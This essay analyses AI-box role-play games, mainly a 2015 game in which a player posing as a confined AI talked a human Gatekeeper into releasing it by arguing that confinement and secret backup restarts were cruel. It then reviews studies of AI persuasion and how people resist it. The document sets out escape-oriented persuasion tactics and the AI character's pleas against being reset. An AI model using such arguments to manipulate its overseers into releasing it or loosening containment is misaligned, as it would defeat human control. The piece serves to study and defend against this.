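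Readers also asked gracefu about threats that would hurt both the guard and the player. One reader preferred not to reveal several such threats but gave a milder example, in which the AI spoils one book or television series after another until the player forfeits. Double's later threat had the same structure but used disgust instead of spoilers.

Whether the rules allow such threats depends partly on an ambiguous phrase, which permits the AI to say anything "with no real world repercussions". The participant who answered questions, who may have been gracefu, first took this to ban any statement that would have such repercussions. A reader replied that the AI may say anything at all, and that the phrase means only that its promises and threats are not binding in the real world. The participant agreed that this was probably the meaning but adopted the stricter reading for future games.

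Under the stricter rule, Double could not have sent the disgusting text. Double never meant to send it, and a false threat might still be legal because the AI party may lie. But a Gatekeeper who knew the rule would have had one more reason to doubt that the program existed. The rule is also so broad that a Gatekeeper who settled disputes strictly could use it to exclude almost any emotional appeal, since a moving plea can upset a real player. It would not have stopped Khoth if the main tactic was to say nothing. To counter that tactic, players would have to limit how long the AI party may stay silent or let the Gatekeeper read a book in the meantime.

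## The 2015 log of a game that the AI party won

In 2015 pinkgothic, playing the AI, persuaded Tarwedge, the Gatekeeper, to let it out of the box. pinkgothic appealed to the guard Tarwedge was playing and did not try to bore or disgust Tarwedge himself. The AI complained that its confinement was cruel, and Tarwedge released it, though he had put pinkgothic's chance of winning at zero. pinkgothic later published the log with a commentary, so readers can see how the conversation led to the release and where a firmer Gatekeeper could have stopped it. The game probably took place in late April or early May, since pinkgothic posted the commentary on LessWrong on 12 September, a little over a month after writing it, and dated the game a little over three months before the commentary was written.

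### A role-player's preparation

pinkgothic's usual hobby was freeform role-playing, in which people improvise a story together by typing in character. The AI-box game looked like a fun variation. pinkgothic expected to lose, but was used to letting characters lose and often preferred it. The Gatekeeper's role was the more worrying one, because on reading the rules pinkgothic felt sure of failing at it without being able to say how. To find out, pinkgothic arranged one game in each role, with different opponents, and took the AI's part mainly out of fairness, because it is more taxing. The game with pinkgothic as Gatekeeper never happened.

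pinkgothic had no plan to improve or destroy the world that could serve as the AI character's motive, and settled on a plain desire to escape from prison. The character was a friendly AI, meaning one whose goals agree with human values, and it wanted to help people and be kind. Tarwedge did not know this, but it mattered to pinkgothic because a settled character is easier to play consistently for two and a half hours.

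pinkgothic also bought two books on how human judgement goes wrong, Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and Yudkowsky's *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Both were irritatingly slow. pinkgothic soon gave up on Kahneman but kept reading Yudkowsky, partly to stay in the mood of someone looking for a way out. About a day before the game, pinkgothic drafted a list of arguments and the order in which to use them. Nearly all of them could lead to the same ending, so the AI could get there from wherever the Gatekeeper took the conversation. The plan for the ending itself was "improvise; panic". The draft also held some personal information about Tarwedge for an emergency. pinkgothic never used it and later thought that it would have backfired.

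Finally, pinkgothic turned a closet with a slanted ceiling into a box, with a lamp, pillows, blankets and a bottle of Coke. It was too comfortable to make anyone desperate to leave, but it kept out distractions and made it easier to play a prisoner.

In 2013, Tuxedage told AI parties that a script makes winning easier. He also suspected that good authors would be much better at the game than other people because they can make readers sympathise with a character. pinkgothic claimed no skill at persuasive argument but had years of practice at inventing characters. The win is consistent with Tuxedage's suspicion, though a single game cannot confirm it.

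Just before play, pinkgothic proposed a backstory and Tarwedge accepted it. Tarwedge would play the head of the project that had created the AI. He had not built it himself, but his competent staff trusted his judgement completely and had left him to decide whether it was a threat. The AI's existence surprised nobody in the story, and nobody knew whether it was friendly or how much it could compute. The proposal seemed routine because pinkgothic had seen similar settings in the few public logs and often ran role-playing games as gamemaster, the player who sets the scene.

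### What survives of the conversation

Tarwedge's internet connection was so unreliable that pinkgothic assumed the game was off, relaxed, and then had to get back into character quickly. At 16:48, in a private chat window, pinkgothic announced that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18 and invited Tarwedge to point out when that time came, which he agreed to do. pinkgothic then gave him the first move, which in hindsight seemed a big mistake because it left the AI reacting to him.

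Tarwedge made his move in a nearly empty public channel, which pinkgothic had joined only to show when they were back online. pinkgothic kept no log of that channel and, caught by surprise, did not think to start one, but Tarwedge's computer recorded the conversation. At 18:30 he said that Windows would restart the machine in 13 minutes and that he would connect his phone to the channel so they could continue. This left a gap in his log, and the two players reconstructed the missing part from memory soon after the game.

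The restart was due at about 18:43, roughly 37 minutes before the release, so the gap probably falls in the last quarter of the game, when the AI made its closing argument. pinkgothic's commentary does not mark which of the quoted lines come from memory. Two people who had just had the conversation agreed on the reconstruction, so the order of the arguments is probably right. The wording of the decisive exchanges is less certain than the wording of the first two hours.

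### Two hours at the Gatekeeper's pace

Tarwedge asked question after question and kept the AI too busy to present its case, as Tuxedage had advised Gatekeepers to do. He explained afterwards that his main aim was to use up the time. He had also considered persuading the AI to stay in the box for "double victory points". The rules did not require the AI to answer him, but pinkgothic felt bound to, and had to keep track of both his questions and the arguments pinkgothic had not yet used.

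Early in the game, pinkgothic nervously let slip a mild version of the argument planned for the end. The AI said that its first motivation was to get out, because it was stuck in a box that felt "really cramped". It said it had enough storage space for years, but found it aggravating to know how to interact with a world it could barely sense. pinkgothic thought this blunder had ruined the game, but decided after rereading the log that it had helped, because the closing argument then followed from something the AI had already said and did not jolt Tarwedge out of the story.

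The AI next showed Tarwedge cautious trust, which pinkgothic could write convincingly because the trust between the players was real. It also stressed repeatedly that he had the right to release it and that refusing even to consider it made no sense. This was true under the agreed backstory, and it helped the AI because a guard who accepts that he has a decision to make can't dismiss the prisoner with a sneer as easily as one who is only following orders.

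Tarwedge answered that the AI was only a prototype. This let him keep his distance and continue asking the questions, but it did little to unsettle pinkgothic, who was content to play a humble machine. The AI then said that he might have created it just for the pleasure of keeping it boxed, but that it would assume he was ethical because he had asked for its trust. Tarwedge responded by trying to present himself as not ethical at all. pinkgothic never fully understood this move, and guessed that he was working towards a logical trap that he did not get to use.

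At one point the AI asked Tarwedge what features it would need before he would regard it as a sapient creature that deserved ethical respect. Tarwedge said his idea of ethics "isn't relevant to the evaluation" and moved on. This was good play, because if he had named the features, the AI could have claimed to have them, and he would have had to explain why he was still holding it prisoner. He then tried to catch the AI in a contradiction about ethics, but pinkgothic, who did not feel strong on ethical theory, dodged most of the questions.

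When Tarwedge announced the restart at 18:30, about two thirds of the time had passed. The log was only about half its final length, and the AI had hardly begun to argue for its release.

### How the subject changed

Soon afterwards, pinkgothic insisted on discussing whether it would be sensible to let the AI out. Judging by the times of two private messages, this discussion began between 18:30 and 18:45. Tarwedge evaded this subject too, until the AI returned to its complaint that keeping it confined was cruel. He seems to have recognised this as the main argument. When he started to answer it, the AI was leading the conversation for the first time.

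Tarwedge later traced his defeat to this moment. He said that he had slipped by engaging the AI on "the actual topic of being out", and then became so wrapped up in the slip that he lost track of the rest. pinkgothic also suggests that by asking so many questions as the head of the project, Tarwedge had become invested in the role, which made it harder for him to step out of it and say that this was only a game. If so, wasting time with questions left him much more attached to his character than typing dull refusals for two hours would have.

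The restart may have contributed too. Tarwedge lost the use of the running notes on his computer at about the time the subject changed. He may also have typed on his phone for a while, which would have slowed him down just as the AI sped up. In the commentary, pinkgothic doesn't connect the restart with the loss of control, and the timing could be a coincidence. Still, the argument may not explain the whole reversal.

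### The closing argument

Set out in order, the AI's case had four steps:

1. The AI is a self-aware mind with almost nothing to sense, and it is cruel to keep such a mind in isolation.
2. Isolation also wears the mind down. The AI will think less and less well and may eventually become useless to its keepers.
3. The keepers could avoid this loss by restarting the AI from a backup. The restored copy would work properly again, because it would remember nothing of what it had suffered.
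4. A copy without those memories cannot tell whether this has already happened. Its keepers may have put it through the same ordeal before, perhaps many times.

The claim of cruelty appeals to the guard's conscience. The warning about declining performance gives even a guard with no conscience a reason to worry, since he presumably wants the AI to work. He can deal with that worry by restarting the AI, but the more he relies on this practical fix, the crueller he looks, because a restart solves his problem without relieving the AI's suffering and erases the only witness's memory of the harm.

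In the log, the AI seems to discover the danger of a restart while typing. It says it is scared that Tarwedge will turn it off when confinement makes it uncooperative, breaks off to swear, and realises that he could simply restore it from a backup. It then begs him to say that it is the first copy he has talked to. It does not want to live through a "nightmarish variant of Groundhog Day" in which it repeats the same day without knowing.

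The AI next asked whether Tarwedge was unwilling even to calm it down by saying that it was definitely the first copy and that nobody was trying to torture it. This request is awkward for a Gatekeeper, because reassuring the AI begins to treat it as someone whose fear matters, while silence suggests that the fear is justified. pinkgothic then had the AI suggest that Tarwedge might be "a laughing sadist", and immediately regretted it, because he had played plenty of sadistic characters and could have cheerfully agreed. That would have made every further appeal to his conscience pointless.

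He did not take the opportunity. He asked a few more questions, which pinkgothic found clumsier than his earlier ones, and then let the AI out. As pinkgothic understood him afterwards, he had either run out of arguments for keeping it in the box or become too confused to remember them. pinkgothic could not see this during the game and stared at the message for about a minute, suspecting a typo, until Tarwedge swore in the private window at 19:21.

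### Why the appeal works

Some people respond to a machine's distress even when they know it is a machine. In a 2018 experiment, a robot asked some of the participants not to switch it off. *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants* gives the reasons of the 14 participants who left it on. Eight felt sorry for it because it had told them it was afraid of the dark, and six did not want to act against its will. One 21-year-old man said that a good human does not want to put "anything or anyone" in a position to experience fear. Tarwedge's AI appealed to both motives, since it was frightened and had said plainly what it wanted.

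Participants in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) gave similar reasons for wanting to help a chatbot. Twenty-eight cited empathy, and 35 who had interacted with a version with a human identity said they were inclined to comfort it because they imagined themselves in its position. pinkgothic's AI made this easy, because people can imagine being in a cramped, empty room more easily than being a superhuman intelligence.

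Neither study asked people to do anything risky, so they are poor evidence that a guard would release a machine he believed to be dangerous. They tell us more about the game, where releasing the AI is as harmless as leaving a robot switched on. Participants who refused to comfort the chatbot mostly said that it was just a program without genuine emotions. In the robot study, people who disliked robots or had little affinity for technology took about as long to switch the robot off whether or not it objected, while those more at ease with robots or technology hesitated longer when it objected. If guards resemble this last group, enthusiasm for the work could make them more vulnerable.

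The log also helps to explain how words in a chat window can take an emotional toll on a player. This had puzzled readers of Tuxedage's 2013 report, including one who claimed a normal amount of empathy. Another reader replied that most winning strategies between strong players rely on finding personal information about the Gatekeeper and using it to break them emotionally. However, pinkgothic won without using the personal details in the draft. The pressure came from a fictional prisoner in distress and a guard who could end that distress. It affected both players, and pinkgothic was physically shaking by the end.

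### Where a Gatekeeper could answer it

The argument shows at most that the AI's present conditions are bad. If the AI has too little to sense, its keepers can give it more, such as a detailed simulated world, recorded music or regular company. They could also pause it between conversations and resume it with its memory intact, so that it doesn't wait with nothing to sense or forget anything. pinkgothic could offer no better defence than such alternatives, and doubted being able to recall them under pressure. The AI party could reply that none of them is enough, but the discussion would then be about improving the box.

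The Gatekeeper could also address a fear of secret restarts without releasing the AI. He could promise never to restore it from a backup without telling it, and could offer it the project's records. The AI might not believe him, but Tarwedge could have pointed out that an AI that refuses to believe anything its keeper says has no reason to ask him for reassurance.

There is a larger gap between the claim that confinement wrongs the AI and the conclusion that the Gatekeeper should let it go. Philosophers have defended the claim. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical whole-brain emulation named Emma, a computer copy of a human brain that thinks as the original would. A company, OpenMind, confines her to its research centre and to secure virtual environments. Emma has an ordinary person's knowledge and beliefs. At first she says she would prefer to leave, then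 she tries to escape, but the security measures stop her every time. The paper argues that such confinement wrongs innocent human prisoners, and that it wrongs Emma because she is innocent too.

A reader of Tuxedage's report had anticipated the same appeal in 2013, suggesting that reasonable people might give in to the argument that it is unchristian or illiberal to imprison beings who have done nothing wrong. Another reader agreed that it would be immoral to lock up an uploaded human mind or something reasonably equivalent.

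Tarwedge's AI was not clearly equivalent to Emma. The thought experiment stipulates that Emma has a human mind and is innocent, whereas the players had agreed that nobody knew whether the AI was friendly. People also accept that it can be right to confine the innocent. A traveller with a deadly infection has done nothing wrong but may have to stay in quarantine, and those who keep the traveller there owe them good food, company and release as soon as it is safe. A Gatekeeper could accept everything the AI said about its suffering and still keep it confined on the same terms.

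The AI's plea gave Tarwedge almost no evidence about whether release was safe. If a friendly AI in its position would beg for mercy with probability *a*, and a hostile one with probability *b*, then hearing the plea multiplies the odds that the AI is friendly by *a*/*b*. A hostile AI that wants to escape has a strong reason to beg, so *b* is probably at least as large as *a*, and the plea should not make the Gatekeeper more confident that the AI is friendly. A hostile AI might also be suffering, in which case keeping it boxed would be cruel, but releasing it would still be a catastrophe.

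One line in the log assumes the missing premise. The AI warned that the same failsafes that kept it friendly would go on torturing it if it stayed in the box. A sympathetic reader will notice the torture, but the AI was also asserting that the failsafes worked and that it was friendly, which nobody in the story knew. Tarwedge could not easily tell whether this was a fact about the setting or only the AI's claim. The reader in *AI box experiment are people still interested* who complained about this ambiguity had a point, because here it concerned the most important fact in the game.

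### Consequentialists

At a LessWrong gathering in Berlin later in 2015, a few people told pinkgothic that the argument would not sway pure consequentialists, and pinkgothic agreed. A consequentialist judges an act only by its results, and so weighs the AI's suffering against everything else that might follow from a release.

The weighing is very one-sided if a hostile AI could kill everyone. Suppose that the Gatekeeper sees one chance in a million that a release would lead to the deaths of all eight billion people. The expected cost is

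8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives.

A consequentialist could fully believe that the AI was miserable and still think that one mind's suffering is less bad than 8,000 deaths. That judgment would change if the AI had vast numbers of suffering copies, or if freeing it would save enough lives, but pinkgothic's AI did not argue for either.

pinkgothic thought that most people do not reason like this in practice, and described themselves as a deontologist first and a consequentialist only as a fallback. A deontologist holds that some acts are wrong in themselves, whatever good they do, and torturing an innocent prisoner is a standard example. This makes the AI's appeal harder to dismiss, but it does not settle the matter. Most deontologists also recognise a duty not to expose other people to grave danger, and a Gatekeeper who feels both duties has a dilemma that pity alone cannot resolve.

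Consequentialists have a different weakness. A commenter on Tuxedage's report described the choice as a comparison of two enormous sums, the expected value of releasing the AI and that of keeping it in. An AI party can mention only the good terms from the first sum and the bad terms from the second, and a Gatekeeper who adds up only what the AI mentions will eventually release it. The commenter thought that people who don't habitually calculate this way would just ignore such arguments. Guards chosen because they are immune to pity might therefore be unusually easy to mislead with selective calculations.

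### Tarwedge's estimates

pinkgothic put a set of questions from Tuxedage's games to Tarwedge before and after play. Three of them were the same both times.

| Tarwedge's estimate of the chance that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a boxed AI that answers questions would win against him | 25% | 90% |
| such an AI would win against the average person | 80% | 100% |
| someone creates a general AI this century | 30% | 50% |

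In the top row, Tarwedge's odds went from 3 to 1 against the AI to 9 to 1 in its favour, a 27-fold shift. He had said he wanted to test his ability to hold firm, and losing to a human who expected to fail was strong evidence against it.

The bottom row is a reason not to read the numbers too literally. Tarwedge's estimate of the chance that engineers will build a general AI by 2100 rose by 20 percentage points, although a game between two role-players provides no evidence about that. He answered the second set of questions shortly after a tense defeat, so some of the change probably reflects his mood. Nobody has reported asking him again after a few weeks.

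Before the game, Tarwedge gave pinkgothic a 0% chance of beating him. Afterwards, he thought pinkgothic would have a 75% chance against the average person. pinkgothic also expected the argument to work on many people, though not everyone, and believed a better player could have made it far more painful.

### Whether the win counts

Tarwedge released the AI 2 hours and 32 minutes after 16:48, two minutes past the time limit. At 19:21 he admitted that he had not thought to check the time.

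The release still counts, because Yudkowsky's protocol and the Tuxedage rules both let play run past the time limit, and Tarwedge accepted that he had lost. The overrun also depends on when the clock is taken to have started. Tarwedge sent his opening message at about 16:50 and joked that the confusion over channels had brought him two minutes closer to victory. If the clock started with that message, the release came almost exactly at the limit of two and a half hours.

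The late release barely weakens the win as evidence of persuasion, because Tarwedge believed the game was still on when he gave in. The win is less impressive as a display of skill. An alarm clock would probably have prevented his loss, and pinkgothic, who had warned that they might not watch the time, had no strategy for making him forget it.

Alexandra Surdina, who reviewed the game and accepted the win, had worried about the competent staff in the backstory. Her worry applies to a specific point in the log, where the AI mentions the failsafes that kept it friendly, because the remark is more believable if competent people built them. Tarwedge's own explanation, that he was drawn into the wrong subject and lost his way, supports her view that the backstory did not decide the result. After the game, pinkgothic had felt like a fraud who must have cheated without noticing, and the feeling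 disappeared completely only when Surdina finished her review.

Another possible flaw is that the AI once claimed to have given Tarwedge a proof, much as the rules let it claim to have given a cure for cancer. pinkgothic used the claim to stand in for the contents of two books, Robert H. Frank's *Passions Within Reason* and the Kahneman book that pinkgothic had given up on. At 18:45, pinkgothic explained in the private window that typing them out was too much work. pinkgothic later thought "proof" was the wrong word, but as far as pinkgothic knew, the claim had no effect on the outcome. The AI did not claim to have proved that it was safe or that Tarwedge had to release it, which would have been much more serious.

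The players' friendship is harder to rule out as a factor in the result. They had played characters together for several years. Tuxedage advised against playing with friends, partly because the AI party can tailor its arguments to a friend and partly because the Gatekeeper will feel more empathy. pinkgothic knew Tarwedge as a stubborn and very compassionate man who hid his compassion well. An argument about cruelty suited such an opponent well, even if pinkgothic had not chosen it for that reason. Tarwedge may also have been reluctant to look heartless in front of a friend. pinkgothic said that they could both easily tell a character from its player, but also felt an absurd relief at not having to question Tarwedge's capacity for compassion.

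### How readers judged the argument

Readers who found the log convincing mostly reasoned about what other people would do. The commenter entirelyuseless thought that somebody would let a boxed AI out even if it were not superintelligent, as long as people accepted that it was sentient (able to feel) and it did not seem obviously evil. Bryan-san concluded that a sane person of average intelligence was very likely to release an AI, and that readers who trusted themselves to keep it boxed should worry about everyone else.

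DefectiveAlgorithm objected to the starting point, arguing that even a very powerful AI would almost certainly not be sentient unless its makers had designed it to be, and that a sentient one would be far more likely to be unfriendly. A Gatekeeper who believes this would take the AI's cries for help as evidence of danger. entirelyuseless replied that few people think this way, so they would not determine whether a real AI got out. That is a fair answer if many people have access to the AI, but a laboratory could choose guards who share DefectiveAlgorithm's opinion.

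bekkerd had already changed sides because of a story. Dragon, a character in the web serial *Worm*, is a well-meaning AI whose dead creator left her under restrictions that stop her from doing good and sometimes force her to do harm. She had convinced bekkerd that they would let an AI out. Another reader, ctintera, pointed out that an unfriendly AI would want to seem like Dragon if that helped its cause. Fiction can tell its audience that a character is good, but a guard has only the character's word for it.

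pinkgothic thought that Tarwedge would make a great Gatekeeper in real life, where he could step away, breathe and talk to other people. A commenter on Tuxedage's report had proposed building such pauses into the box. There would be scheduled breaks and a delay before any release could take effect. Someone else would read the transcript and could call a halt if the guard seemed to need one, and a hidden second guard, whom the AI could not address, would have to agree to the release. Against pinkgothic's argument these measures look promising, because Tarwedge gave in while he was confused and could not find his way back to his reasons for refusing. A colleague could have reminded him of them.

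The necessary length of the delay is uncertain. SoundLogic released Tuxedage in 2013 and, after a fair amount of thought, no longer endorsed the decision. But he did not regard it as a purely momentary lapse, and described a phase of wanting to let the AI out that had lasted "quite a while". A guard in that state might sit through a ten-minute break and still open the box.

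## What controlled studies of persuasion add

When a Gatekeeper gives in, as Tarwedge did, nobody can rerun the game with a different argument to find out what persuaded them. Experiments come closer, because researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to different conversations and compare what they think or do afterwards. Many such experiments appeared in 2025 and 2026, mostly with a language model as the persuader. Unlike Gatekeepers, the participants generally had not set out to refuse anything, so the results apply to the game only indirectly.

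### AI against fundraisers and debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. Each of 2,888 participants chatted by text with a canvasser, with Claude, or with an AI that kept to a neutral topic, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

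Much of the AI's advantage lay in the size of the gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. That smaller figure is the better comparison for the game, because a Gatekeeper either releases the AI or doesn't. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation. Even a short-lived effect would matter with a real guard, because the AI needs to be released only once.

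The same team ran three experiments on opinions about British policies. The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points further on a 100-point scale than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved participants a further 4.6 points. Among people who had opposed the policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Changing sides is more like releasing the AI than a shift of a few points is, but these participants, unlike gatekeepers, had never promised to hold out.

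The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. These results support Tuxedage's advice that speed matters. They also suggest that a person playing the AI lacks an advantage a real one would have, so the game may understate the danger.

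Earlier models had no such lead. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found AI about as persuasive as humans on average. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the advertisements.

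### A conversation the listener cannot leave

People in these experiments agreed to sit through an argument, which they seldom do in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

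Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The difference can't be attributed to secrecy alone, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and its users may have seen few arguments.

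Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open argument. Tadepalli likewise sees no sign outside the laboratory of the persuasive power measured in the studies. But the AI-box rules do force the Gatekeeper into an open argument, and the Tuxedage rules add a penalty for leaving it, so a Gatekeeper is in much the same position as the people whose opinions moved by 21 points.

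### Tailoring

Tuxedage thought that each opponent might have a "difficult, subjective" trigger that the AI party had to find, though he did not believe in an easy, universal one for controlling people. Experiments on political opinion offer little support for the idea of individual triggers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 models. Clark reports in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 422* that extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, and that both mattered more than personalization.

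Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared four kinds of AI-written argument, including some tailored to the reader's traits and beliefs and some that drew the reader into a conversation. All four changed opinions, by roughly 2.5 to 4 points according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), but the results did not support the theories that predicted tailoring and interaction would work better. In the *Levers* experiments, by contrast, a conversation with GPT-4o persuaded people 41% more than a fixed message did.

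A personal approach did not clearly help human persuaders either. The persuaders Hackenburg and colleagues recruited said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones.

Tailoring did better in a study of shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that AI assistants could steer most purchases to sponsored products. Of the ways the assistants promoted a product, only personalization significantly predicted success, although their caveats and flat descriptions of rival products were stronger predictors. Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found that people could recognise that an AI was drawing on their personal circumstances and still change their rankings in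 its favour.

This tailoring is very different from what happened in the games. A researcher usually has a few survey answers to work with, while Ra lived with datawitch, and pinkgothic had spent years role-playing with Tarwedge. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their result concerns strangers and may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. The experiments are good evidence that a short profile of a Gatekeeper would add little to a political argument, but they don't show how persuasive a close friend could be with an argument about cruelty.

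### Warnings

Every Gatekeeper knows that the other player wants to be released. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested how such knowledge affects persuasion by having 1,500 British adults talk to the same chatbot under different notices. With no notice, support for the policy it argued for rose by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label identifying it as an AI made no difference, and support rose by 13.1 points. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, the rise fell to 6.3 points. The label probably failed because people didn't need it, as at least 98% in every group knew they had talked to an AI. People who had seen the instructions reported arguing back more.

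A much vaguer warning can work about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would take gave no significant extra protection. One experiment also asked participants to choose between two charities for a $100 donation, but the researchers averaged that choice with four opinion questions, so the overall result mostly reflects opinion.

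Other warnings failed:

- UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a news report, describes an experiment in which 2,500 people consulted a biased AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty. Their views moved towards the AI's, and warnings before or after the task did not help.
- *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports on a chatbot that took the user's side in a personal matter. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them.
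- In the shopping experiments by Salvi and colleagues, standard transparency measures did remarkably little to reduce the steering.

In the experiments where warnings worked, the chatbot argued for a position, so a warned participant had something to argue against. Where warnings failed, the chatbot helped with a task or agreed with the user. That may explain the difference, though the studies were not designed to compare the two situations. If so, the warning built into the game protects a Gatekeeper better against open argument than against an AI party who behaves like a friend or a helpful assistant.

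Practice may also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants were less susceptible to AI persuasion afterwards, although neither their self-rated knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the change. The result lends some support to the LessWrong reader who wanted future guards to hold practice games, but the lesson taught people how a model works rather than giving them practice at refusing.

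Half the usual effect is still sizeable, so a warning alone does not make people immovable. Gatekeepers, however, have also decided in advance to refuse, and in some games they have money at risk. The experiments did not measure how much either adds to resistance.

### Confidence and resistance

datawitch and Tarwedge were both certain that they would win. Experiments provide some evidence that people fail to notice an AI's influence, which could make them overconfident. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements and a neutral one. They found the two about equally convincing, and the researchers inferred that they were unaware of the influence. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because a person can notice pressure and still give both chatbots the same score.

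*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often individuals changed their minds. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. An adviser that always argued for the wrong answer still persuaded people 48% of the time when they weren't told the correct answers, and 21% of the time when they were told after each conversation. A Gatekeeper gets no such feedback, because the AI party supplies the result of every test in the story. But the questions were hard, and people who are unsure about a physics puzzle are less committed to their answer than people who have resolved to keep a box shut.

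Suspicion did not reliably help people spot falsehoods either. In the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners' feeling that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Eder and colleagues distinguish scepticism from resistance, since someone can distrust AI in general and still lack the knowledge to reject a particular recommendation. A direct test of overconfidence would ask people beforehand how likely they were to give in, then compare their answers with what they did. pinkgothic's questionnaire did this, but only for one person, Tarwedge.

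### Language models in the box

Reports of box games with a language model in either role are little more than anecdotes. In the forum thread *ChatGPT getting out of the box*, a reader gave ChatGPT a description of the game and posted the guard's half of the dialogue. Neither side clearly won, and such an exercise cannot show whether the model would persuade a person who meant to refuse.

MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which one model tries to talk another into paying it, somewhat resembles the AI-box game because the persuader seeks a specific concession. *Train Yourself as an LLM* suggests that tests between two models may overestimate how easily people would give in to the same request. Clark reports a similar finding from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where models playing voters were easier to persuade than human participants. A loss by a language model playing the Gatekeeper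 would therefore be weak evidence that a human would lose too.

### From an average shift to one refusal

An average shift in opinion is not enough to estimate the chance of a release. An average rise of 6 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by 6 points, or that 6 people in 100 moved from one end of the scale to the other while the rest did not move. If these were 100 Gatekeepers who began firmly opposed to release, the first pattern might produce no releases, while the second would produce six.

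The starting point also matters. Suppose that people's inclination to say yes follows a bell curve, and that a conversation shifts everyone by half a standard deviation. If a proportion *p* would have said yes before, the proportion afterwards is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + 0.5),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A group that started at 40% would rise to 60%, a gain close to the 21 points that Velez and colleagues measured. A group that started at 1% would reach only 3.4%. A conversation that changes many undecided minds may therefore hardly affect people who are determined to refuse.

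AI parties won about a third of the few reported games, far more than 3.4%. Chance and selective reporting could account for part of the gap. Some Gatekeepers may also have been less determined than they believed, and two hours with a friend may be much more persuasive than fifteen minutes with a stranger. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by paying a large group to refuse one request, then randomly varying the length of the conversation and how well the persuader knew them.

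*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour, and found that a conversation's effect on one can be a poor guide to its effect on the other. Older research on requests shows a similar gap between agreeing and acting. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* covers the "door-in-the-face" technique, in which the persuader makes an outrageous request, expects a refusal and then asks for something smaller. In one replication, 51% of people complied after this opening, against 34% without it. But a pooled analysis found that the technique increases verbal agreement without a statistically significant effect on what people go on to do.

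In the game, the guard only has to type the words to release the AI, so a technique that obtains only verbal agreement could be enough to win. A guard who agreed to release a real AI would still have to open the box.
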